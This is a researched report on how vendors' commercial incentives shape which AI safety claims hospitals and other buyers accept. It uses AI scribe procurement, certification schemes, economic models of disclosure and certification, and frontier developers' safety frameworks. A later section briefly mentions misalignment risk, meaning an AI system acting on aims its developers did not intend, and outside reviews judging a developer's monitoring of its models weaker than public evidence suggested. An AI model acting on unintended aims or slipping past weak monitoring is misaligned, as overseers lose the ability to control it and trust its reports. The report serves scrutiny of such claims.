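# How AI vendors' commercial incentives shape what buyers accept as safe

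## What AI buyers are told about safety, and by whom

Hospitals, insurers and government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build and can seldom inspect. Before signing, they rely on what the vendor tells them, guidance from industry bodies, and certificates. A vendor is any company that sells or licenses an AI system, whether or not it built the underlying model. A safety claim is a vendor's statement that its system is accurate, reliable, unbiased, secure or unlikely to cause harm. Vendors have a commercial interest in how buyers judge these claims, because they can lose a sale if the buyer's test is demanding. Some of them also help write the questionnaires and standards that buyers use. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where hospitals have adopted AI quickly and sometimes publish accounts of their purchases.

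### A hospital system buys a scribe

In February 2024 McLeod Health, a nonprofit with seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, began looking for an AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod chose one. McLeod had no large research department, but it designed the process to keep vendor influence low, and many buyers will have done less.

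About 60 scribes were in use by March 2025, according to PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). Listings from AVIA, an online marketplace, and KLAS, a firm that interviews vendors' customers and publishes ratings, helped McLeod narrow the field to four. KLAS gives hospitals most of its ratings free in return for feedback and makes its money by selling subscriptions to the software companies it rates. KLAS says that subscribing does not change a score, and that it once lost nearly $1 million in a year after refusing to delay an unwelcome report. Even if subscribing doesn't affect scores, ratings based on interviews reflect what customers have noticed, and customers who never checked notes against recordings cannot report an error rate.

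Other hospitals start with a request for proposals, the document that tells bidders what to answer. A vendor can supply this text too. Heidi, an AI scribe company, offers hospitals a ready-made *Ambient AI RFP Template*, whose advertised contents include privacy law, security standards and criteria for return on investment.

The buyer then sends the vendor a questionnaire. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of health care companies and providers that advises the US government on threats to the sector, includes a long example in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The buyer asks whether the system stores patient data, which security frameworks the vendor follows and how often it commissions penetration tests (staged break-ins). Another question is "Do you implement Responsible AI principles?" The vendor writes the answers and picks the supporting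 documents. The council warns against relying only on standard questionnaires and security certificates, and advises buyers to check claims with the vendor's existing customers.

Even a fully candid vendor could tell buyers only a limited amount about safety. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, 2026) argues that vendors are well placed to describe the model and its training, but that few have systematic evidence on whether clinicians catch errors on screen, and that they can see very little of the results in a particular clinic. Buyers, by contrast, have trouble assessing the model itself. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, notes that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary.

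McLeod took the most care with the demonstration. Three of its physicians acted out 15 scripted visits, with staff and managers playing the patients. The scripts included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. The vendors recorded the visits and immediately handed over their unedited notes. Twenty-five evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which company had produced which. Vendor 1 came first with 57 points, followed by vendor 2 with 44 and vendor 3 with 25. McLeod dropped the fourth company over price and contract terms.

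Vendor 2 won the contract after the next round, in which the two leading vendors demonstrated their products inside Epic, the hospital's electronic health record (EHR). This time the vendors' own staff played the clinician. Nearly 20 physicians saw both demonstrations, and 90 percent preferred vendor 2. The technical reviewers agreed, citing its voice commands, chart summaries and help with billing codes. McLeod's leaders then cancelled a planned side-by-side trial. The one blinded comparison of the notes themselves did not decide the purchase. This does not show that vendor 2's notes were unsafe, because the evaluators had ranked overall quality and nobody had published a count of dangerous errors for either product.

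Alongside the demonstrations, McLeod's own informatics and security staff reviewed each vendor's technology and data safety. This was more independent than a questionnaire, but such reviews still rely on certificates and test summaries from the vendor.

Frost gave little detail about the contract beyond a later switch to pricing by use with a monthly cap, but other vendors' terms show what a buyer may sign. PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026) bars customers from disclosing the results of any performance testing of the scribe to third parties, so a hospital that repeated McLeod's blinded comparison could not share the scores with another hospital. It also makes the customer solely responsible for obtaining consent to the recording. Abridge's *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement* makes the clinician responsible for obtaining patients' consent. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests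 terms that favour the buyer more, such as prompt notice when performance falls below an agreed baseline and test records for every new version, but its list of clauses to negotiate also includes confidentiality of test results.

McLeod's 90-day pilot carried no usage fees. Time spent in notes fell by 28 percent among the 23 clinicians whose data McLeod analysed, and projected revenue rose by $2,629 per clinician per month. Patients' ratings of how well clinicians listened also improved. The pilot results report accuracy as a survey score of 7.5 out of 10 from the 18 clinicians who replied. Frost acknowledged that McLeod ran no internal audits beyond its standard processes. Staff at the scribe company Suki supplied summary extracts for the financial analysis, and a co-author checked them against the hospital's own records and found no discrepancies. Suki invited Frost onto its advisory board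 after he submitted the paper. The invitation came long after the purchase and is not evidence of influence on the choice.

Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the product, and the vendor often holds the data. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The vendor calculated how much of each draft the physician had kept. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that, because of technical problems, the hospital received note-level figures for only 960 of the notes. The hospital had to build its own survey to learn what the errors were.

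### Six meanings of "safe"

A vendor, a security officer and a physician can all call the same scribe safe and mean different things.

| Meaning | What it requires of a scribe | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate output | The note matches the consultation | Error counts against a recording |
| No harm to patients | Mistakes do not lead to injury | Severity ratings, incident reports |
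| Equal performance across groups | Notes are as good for one group of patients as for another | Error rates by accent, language, age and so on |
| Data security | Outsiders cannot reach recordings or notes | Penetration tests, security audits |
| Legal compliance | Its use satisfies privacy, consent and device law | Consent records, contracts, regulatory filings |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | The underlying model declines to help with, say, a weapon | Tests with hostile prompts |

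*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) uses a common definition of a patient safety event: any process, action or omission that causes or could cause patient harm. This includes near misses, in which no patient is injured.

The Davis figures show why accuracy is a poor guide to harm. Physicians there rated 356 draft notes and scored each error by how dangerous it would be if nobody corrected it. Omissions were the most common fault, appearing in 64 notes, while 41 notes contained a hallucination, meaning content that the source material does not support. Nine of the 41 hallucinations carried a serious risk, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions, so a hallucination was about twice as likely to carry a serious risk. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. A vendor could cut its total error rate by fixing omissions and still leave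 most of the serious hallucinations in place. The ratio is rough because the numbers are small and the physicians were volunteers judging their own visits, but even with better data, an error count would not measure severity.

It is even harder to tell from an accuracy test whether a scribe works equally well for different groups of patients. The same physicians reported bias in only 4 of the 356 notes, but they judged one note at a time, asking whether its contents might lead to unfair treatment. If the scribe dropped more details when a patient had a strong accent, each of those notes would look like an ordinary omission, and the pattern would emerge only when someone compared error rates between groups. Taylor and colleagues linked the ratings to patient characteristics to describe their sample, but reported no such comparison. Studies also use "bias" to mean different things. In the trial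 behind *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 16 percent of surveyed staff saw bias in the output, but the bias described was a pull towards particular diagnoses and their typical features, which is a different fault from serving some patients worse than others.

### How a vendor's definition reaches the buyer

Buyers learn about safety most directly from the vendor's own framework, which includes the documents that set out what the company counts as safe and the measures it reports to customers. In the Davis pilot, for example, the vendor calculated the share of each draft that survived editing, and Taylor and colleagues used the figure, alongside the physicians' own ratings, as a secondary indicator of note quality. A note scores 100 percent on this measure if the physician changes nothing, whether because the note was perfect or because the physician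 signed it without reading. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes unchanged, and a buyer cannot tell from the score alone whether those notes were perfect or unread.

The second channel is marketing, which is often made to look like an evaluation. Abridge (2026) published a piece with a Northwestern executive on why that hospital system chose Abridge's product after a "rigorous multi-vendor evaluation". The evaluation may well have been rigorous, but this account of it comes from the vendor that won. The *Medical AI Scribe Buyer's Guide 2025* (2025), from the vendor Sully.ai, has "Clinical Data" in its title, but its summary offers pricing models, specialty support, integration advice and a calculator for return on investment. Buyers also care about money and convenience without a vendor's prompting. According to the American Hospital Association's *3 Takeaways from Cleveland Clinic's AI Scribe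 Pilot Process and System Selection*, the clinic tried five scribes and scored documentation quality together with features, clinicians' satisfaction, ease of implementation and financial return.

The third channel is checklists, frameworks and certificates that vendors help write. It is the hardest to see because the vendor's name is not on the cover. Two Suki employees helped write the framework that Biro published for hospitals choosing a scribe. It gives sensible advice, including local tests for hallucinations and omissions, but Biro and coauthors openly state that they left out patient safety assessments, ethics, privacy and data security. They also present it as a practical way to meet parts of a hospital certification in responsible AI. A hospital that used the framework as its only checklist would miss the areas where patients are most at risk.

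Guidance that vendors help write can still be strict with them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council guide has primary authors from Philips, BD and Boston Scientific, and a co-lead from Censinet, which sells risk-management software. Yet it asks vendors to accept audits and to indemnify customers for AI outputs. Vendor authorship is a reason to look for gaps in a checklist, but each gap still has to be found individually.

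### Attestation, audit, certification and accreditation

Buyers meet several kinds of formal assurance, and they differ mainly in who has looked at what.

Self-attestation is a vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement, without supporting evidence. NHS England's registry of AI scribe suppliers relies on something close to this. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any supplier. Local NHS organisations remain responsible for safe deployment, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*.

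In a third-party audit, someone other than the buyer or vendor examines the evidence. For example, many hospitals request a SOC 2 report, for which an outside accountant checks a company's controls over data. The vendor commonly chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

Certification is a body's formal statement that something meets a written standard, and the thing certified matters more than the certificate's title.

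- **A product.** The federal programme for EHR software tests whether the software has required functions.
- **A company's management process.** The security standard ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information risk. A well-run company can still sell a scribe that invents diagnoses.
- **A buyer's own governance.** The certifier looks at the hospital's policies, staff training and monitoring.

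The last kind is easy to misread. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first US health system to earn the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the programme does not validate or certify individual AI products. A patient can learn from the certificate that the hospital has a process for judging its tools, but not how often its AI scribe makes mistakes.

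Accreditation usually means judging a whole organisation, such as a hospital, against a broad set of standards, though it can also mean the approval that a certifier itself obtains. The Joint Commission both accredits and certifies. It joined with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to write AI guidance and build the certification, aiming to reach more than 80 percent of US health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). According to the Joint Commission, CHAI had developed its practices with hospitals, patient groups, startups and technology providers, so this is also an example of the third channel.

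### The regulators, and the question

Four US agencies matter most:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices, including false claims about products.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that qualifies as a medical device.
- The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) runs the certification of EHR software and sets transparency rules for it.
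- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the large public insurance programmes and sets conditions for the hospitals they pay.

Joyce and colleagues call this framework fragmented and often confusing, and say that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority and sometimes outside any federal regulation. Clinicians can therefore use a scribe like McLeod's with patients before any federal agency has checked any of its notes.

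That leaves a great deal to the vendor, partly for the innocent reason that the vendor holds the information. Vendors are also not to blame for everything that buyers fail to measure. McLeod's own leaders chose to judge their pilot by time, money and satisfaction, and errors are slow and expensive to count. The question is how far vendors' commercial interests, rather than buyers' priorities or the difficulty of measurement, determine which kinds of safety buyers check and which they take on trust.

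## Economic theory: what happens when sellers define quality

Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which sellers know more about a product than buyers do, a situation they call information asymmetry. The main models deal with used cars, job applicants and boxes of apples rather than AI. They are still useful here because each starts from stated premises, and a reader can check which ones hold for a hospital buying an AI scribe.

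### Buyers who cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) assumes that owners of used cars know how good their cars are and that buyers know only the average. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price, and owners will keep any car that is worth more to them than that price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car should be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average falls again. No cars sell at all, because at any price the average car on offer is worth less than that price to a buyer.

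About 60 AI scribes are on sale, so the market has not collapsed. A software company can sell the same good product many times, so it has little reason to withdraw it when the price is low. Hospitals can judge some of the quality themselves, such as whether the note arrives promptly and reads well. Vendors also know less about how their products perform in use than the car owners in Akerlof's model knew about their cars.

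A milder effect does carry over. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. A vendor that spends a million dollars removing hallucinations that no hospital counts will make AI scribes as a class slightly more trustworthy but will still charge the same price. Akerlof expected institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licensing to develop in response. Much of the later theory is about when these remedies work.

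### When a certificate separates safe vendors from unsafe ones

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Education teaches the workers nothing useful in this model, but any y\* between 1 and 2 sorts them perfectly, solely because education costs the less productive group more.

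The same reasoning applies to a safety certificate. Let P be the extra amount that buyers pay for a certified product, and let c_safe and c_unsafe be what a safe and an unsafe vendor must spend to get the certificate, including any work needed to pass. The certificate separates the two only if

c_safe < P < c_unsafe

Suppose a hospital would pay $300,000 for a scribe it knew to be safe and $200,000 for one it knew to be unsafe, so P is $100,000. The certifier runs a blinded error test on recorded visits. A safe vendor spends $40,000 on fees and staff time. An unsafe vendor would first have to rebuild part of its product, which would cost $250,000. Only the safe vendor applies, so the hospital can rely on the certificate.

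Now suppose the certifier reviews written policies instead. The safe vendor spends $20,000, and the unsafe vendor spends $30,000 because it has to write the policies from scratch. Both costs are below the $100,000 premium, so both vendors get certified, and hospitals can't use the certificate to tell them apart. Hospitals eventually notice this. If half of certified products are safe, a certified product is worth $250,000 to a buyer and the premium shrinks to $50,000, which still exceeds both vendors' costs. A vendor that dropped the certificate would look unsafe and get $200,000, so nobody drops it. Spence found the same pattern in hiring, where a job requirement that conveys no information can persist because each applicant would lose by ignoring it.

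A certificate is worth more in a larger market, because the vendor pays for it once but earns the premium on every contract the certificate helps it win. With three hospitals as customers, P in the first example becomes $300,000, and the unsafe vendor would now find it worth spending $250,000 to pass. Buyers benefit if that money goes into repairing the product. If the vendor can instead tune the product to the test, the certificate no longer separates safe products from unsafe ones. A certificate for a product with hundreds of customers therefore needs a test that no vendor can pass without making the product safe, however much it spends. Tests can also cost too much. A safe start-up with one customer would not pay $150,000 to earn $100,000, and buyers might then mistake it for an unsafe one.

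### Why sellers might disclose everything

More optimistic theorists argue that buyers can learn the truth without certificates by distrusting sellers who stay silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later, but may be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. The buyer likewise concludes that a box with no label is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they state the true number. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose, which lowers buyers' opinion of everyone still silent, so the next best disclose as well, and so on down. Grossman showed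 that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but cannot misreport it.

If AI buyers could reason this way, they would pay a vendor that didn't disclose its hallucination rate only what they would pay for the worst scribe on the market. But several of the premises are doubtful.

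Unravelling requires a claim that somebody can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. The question "Do you implement Responsible AI principles?", from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample questionnaire, invites a similarly unverifiable answer. A vendor's claim to hold a current ISO 27001 certificate is closer to the diamond's weight because it can be checked, so unravelling should work fairly well there.

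The seller also has to know the answer, and the buyer has to know that the seller knows. A vendor may never have measured how often its AI scribe leaves out a medication. Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are uninformed, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed too. This gives a vendor a reason not to run a test that might go badly, since it can then stay silent without holding a bad result that could leak or come up in a lawsuit.

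Buyers must know what to ask and be able to absorb the answers. Grossman conceded in a footnote that a disclosure law may help where quality is so vague that consumers have no idea which questions matter. Milgrom showed that when a seller has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only k of them, the seller reports the k most favourable. A vendor with ten error rates and a form with room for three might report 1, 2 and 2 percent. A careful buyer can infer that the other seven are at least 2 percent, but not whether they are 3 percent or 30, and a hurried buyer may not infer anything.

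Finally, Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure isn't cheap. Hospitals decline to count a scribe's errors because of the expense, and an honest vendor might do the same, so a blank on the form is weaker evidence of bad quality than the apple example suggests.

### Effort goes to what buyers measure

The discussion so far has treated the seller's quality as fixed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when quality depends on how someone divides limited effort between tasks, only some of which the payer can measure. Their leading example was the proposal to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina even gave pupils the answers.

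In the model, a worker keeps shifting effort towards whichever task pays more for the next hour. If a task can't be measured, its rate of pay is zero, and any reward for the measured task draws effort away from it. When tasks do not compete for effort, the best reward rate for a task is

α = B / (1 + r·C·σ²)

where B is the value of a little more effort to the payer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The noisier the measurement, the weaker the reward should be. When tasks do compete, the payer must also subtract from B the value of the unmeasured work that each extra bit of measured work displaces. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the best reward for the measured one is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing early: a builder chasing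 the bonus would skimp on details that the owner cannot check.

A hospital influences what a vendor's engineers work on by choosing which AI scribe to buy and renew, even though it doesn't set their pay. If it chooses based on minutes saved and physician satisfaction, a vendor that moves engineers from finding omissions to speeding up the interface will win more contracts. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the hospital's choice of measures contributes as much to the result as the vendor's desire for revenue.

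The distortion depends on the tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both. Some safety work on scribes is like this, because a physician who finds fewer mistakes spends less time editing. But an omission the physician never notices takes no time to edit, so a vendor paid for saving time gains nothing by fixing it. The theory therefore predicts that vendors will neglect errors that are both serious and easy to overlook.

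### Vendors who pay their own assessors

An outside assessor could measure what the hospital cannot, but under issuer-pays the assessor's customer is the vendor. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) showed that in a class of markets, even without bribery or false results, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

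In an example from *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026), a seller earns 0.25 if buyers believe it is average and nothing if they believe it is the worst. The certifier charges 0.25 for a certificate and tests nobody. Every seller except the very worst buys one, because buyers would assume that a product without a certificate is the worst. Buyers still treat certified sellers as average, as they did before the certifier arrived, and the certifier collects everything the sellers earn.

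Celik and Strausz then let the certifier improve on this by offering several certificates at different prices, so that sellers reveal what they know about their own products by which one they choose. They found that a monopolist will make full use of this option but hold back on new testing, and sometimes do none. More informative tests force the certifier to leave more of the profit with good sellers, who could otherwise pick a cheaper certificate and expect to do well on it. This may be the more worrying result for AI, because much of what a hospital wants to know about errors is something the vendor doesn't know either.

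Pass/fail labels are common outside AI. *Coarse Grades*, a study of how certifiers choose their grades, observes that certifiers that issue such labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. Even so, Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that the presence of a certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

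Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, found that competition between bond-rating agencies can instead make matters worse, because it gives issuers more agencies to shop among. In their model, agencies may inflate ratings to win business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value.

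Shopping for assessors can mislead buyers even when every assessor is honest. Suppose an unsafe product has a 20 percent chance of passing any one assessment by luck. A vendor that tries three independent assessors and publishes only the best result has a 49 percent chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8³). Whether competition among assessors helps or hurts therefore depends largely on whether buyers can see the attempts the vendor abandoned. In credit ratings, buyers often could not see them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission noted in 2008 that an issuer could pay the rating agency a break-up fee and the agency might never publish the unwelcome rating.

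Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, make a case for letting sellers pay for certification. When sellers pay, a missing certificate is informative because buyers can ask why the seller went without one, whereas buyers who commission the tests themselves learn nothing from the fact that a product is untested. The paper concludes that certifiers themselves prefer transparency, so regulators need not push them towards it. Like Grossman's related argument, this one depends on buyers treating a missing certificate as bad news.

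### Reputation, liability and rivals

People buy many things they can't inspect, from aspirin to airline tickets, and mostly get what they paid for. Economists have good explanations for this too.

The best-known reason for sellers to keep quality high is repeat business. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981), as summarised in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), sellers expect future prices above the cost of production and keep quality high to protect those profits. A seller who cheats gains now but loses the later profits.

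A vendor's incentive to do safety work depends on how likely customers are to discover that it was skipped. Suppose a vendor earns $1 million a year from honest business and could save another $500,000 a year by skipping safety work, but would lose all its customers if they found out. At an interest rate of 10 percent, honest business has a present value of $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent a year, cheating is worth only $2.5 million (1.5 / (0.1 + 0.5)), so the vendor has reason to do the work even without a regulator. If the chance is 2 percent, cheating is worth $12.5 million and the vendor does better by skipping the work. The two options are worth the same when the chance of discovery is 5 percent a year.

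So reputation should give a scribe vendor a strong incentive to fix anything physicians notice in daily use, such as crashes, slow notes and absurd hallucinations. The incentive should be much weaker for a dropped symptom that delays a diagnosis by two years, since by then few people would think of the note. Switching costs weaken it further, because a hospital that has built a scribe into its EHR and trained hundreds of clinicians will tolerate many problems before it changes vendors.

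Reputation is the weakest check on vendors when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. Patients do not choose their hospital's AI scribe. They have even less say over the software an insurer uses for prior authorization, in which it decides before treatment whether to pay. A wrongful refusal hurts the patient and may save the insurer money, so the insurer could be satisfied with a harmful product.

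Liability can apply in these cases because an injured patient can sue without being a customer. Suppose an AI scribe's errors cause $5 million of harm a year and $1 million of testing would prevent it. A vendor that must pay for all the harm will run the tests. If successful claims against the vendor cover only 10% of the harm, it expects to pay $500,000, so skipping the tests is cheaper. That percentage is lower when the harm is slow and untraceable, or when contracts make the clinician responsible for the note.

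Vendors can also take on liability voluntarily. Grossman showed that where quality is too costly to prove, a seller can guarantee against an event that everyone can observe, such as a breakdown. A warranty improves on a certificate because its cost to an unsafe vendor rises with every sale. It works only if customers claim, a problem that Golding (1982) took up in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality When Some Consumers Do Not Seek Redress*. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often. Scribe vendors have a legitimate reason not to. His model assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure, but physicians are supposed to read the note before signing it, so a vendor can fairly refuse to insure a hospital against careless reading.

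That leaves competitors, who have the expertise to test a false claim and can win a sale by exposing it. They are most useful when the claim is specific and cheap to test. They have less reason to act if their own product has the same fault, or if exposing it would put hospitals off AI scribes altogether. Contract terms like PointClickCare's, which stop customers from sharing test results, also deprive rivals of evidence. And a rival cannot easily expose harm that nobody has traced to a product.

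### What the evidence should show

These theories differ enough that evidence can distinguish between them. The more pessimistic models of how commercial incentives shape safety claims lead to four predictions.

1. Vendors will give precise figures for what buyers already reward or can easily check, such as time saved and security controls, and vague statements about serious errors that are easy to miss. Vendors that routinely publish severity-rated error rates without a customer or regulator demanding them would count against this.
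2. The most widely held certificates will be those that cost an unsafe vendor little more than a safe one. If certified products make clearly fewer dangerous errors in independent tests than uncertified ones, the prediction is wrong.
3. When vendors help write rules and standards, they will accept requirements about policies and processes more readily than requirements to publish results for each product. Rule-making records can settle this, provided that they also show what vendors' objections had to do with cost or feasibility.
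4. Vendors' claims will hold up best where mistakes surface quickly and hurt the buyer, and worst where harm is slow, hard to trace or borne by patients. If reputation and liability are enough on their own, independent tests should roughly match vendors' figures in both cases.

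## What vendors' own documents count as safety

A hospital choosing an AI scribe wants to know how often the notes contain a dangerous mistake, whether some groups of patients get worse notes, and how many of the mistakes its own physicians will miss. Vendors publish a great deal about safety, sometimes hundreds of pages at a time, but very little of it answers those questions. The contract, which the vendor's lawyers write, can describe the product very differently from the brochure.

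### Safety frameworks and system cards

Many scribes run on a large language model that another company trained. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish safety frameworks describing which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. With each major model they also publish a system card, a long version of the model card (a structured summary of a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits).

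The frameworks are mostly about catastrophes. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. None of these categories covers ordinary product errors, such as an AI scribe leaving a drug allergy out of a patient's note.

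System cards come closer to what a hospital needs. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version had a hallucination rate 65 percent lower than an earlier model, o3, on prompts like those ChatGPT users send. The hospital still doesn't have a rate for its scribe, because the scribe starts from a recording and its vendor adds speech recognition, instructions and checks of its own. A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions, the most common fault in the Davis notes.

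The developer sets the thresholds in its framework and can change them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

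Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. One executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote of avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In a statement that Firstpost quoted, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

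Companies rarely admit that rivals led them to change their safety standards, so Anthropic's admission is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure on how a vendor defines safety. It is less clear what Anthropic should have done instead, because if a careful developer stops alone, customers can buy from a less careful one. But every developer can reason this way, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages more loosening. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

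A hospital that had counted the pause pledge in Anthropic's favour in 2025 would have had no say when Anthropic removed it. By the end of May Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold can be stricter than the old one, but the developer still decides where to set it.

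METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report could easily have overestimated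 that monitoring.

METR has since had much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would work with employee-like access, and argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The first results came in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible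 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This is a serious check, and the evaluators clearly felt free to disagree with the company. But readers still have to trust METR for much of it, and none of it covers the accuracy of medical notes.

### Safety as a selling point

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It also accused the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the signatories included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.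 *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion.

A thousand signatures show that many informed people distrust the company, but they add no facts about its models. The word "quietly" is also hard to reconcile with the February announcement and press statements. The charge about branding is more plausible, because a reputation for safety is plainly worth money to a company selling shares.

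Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar criticisms in October from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were costly, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

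Amodei's broader defence is that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always then became more interested in the practice, and that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. He gives no figures for either effect, but if he is right, frontier safety documents do more to win over engineers than to win over hospital purchasing departments.

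### HealthBench

Several AI companies have built their own benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with medicine, so a hospital may find it more relevant than anything in a safety framework.

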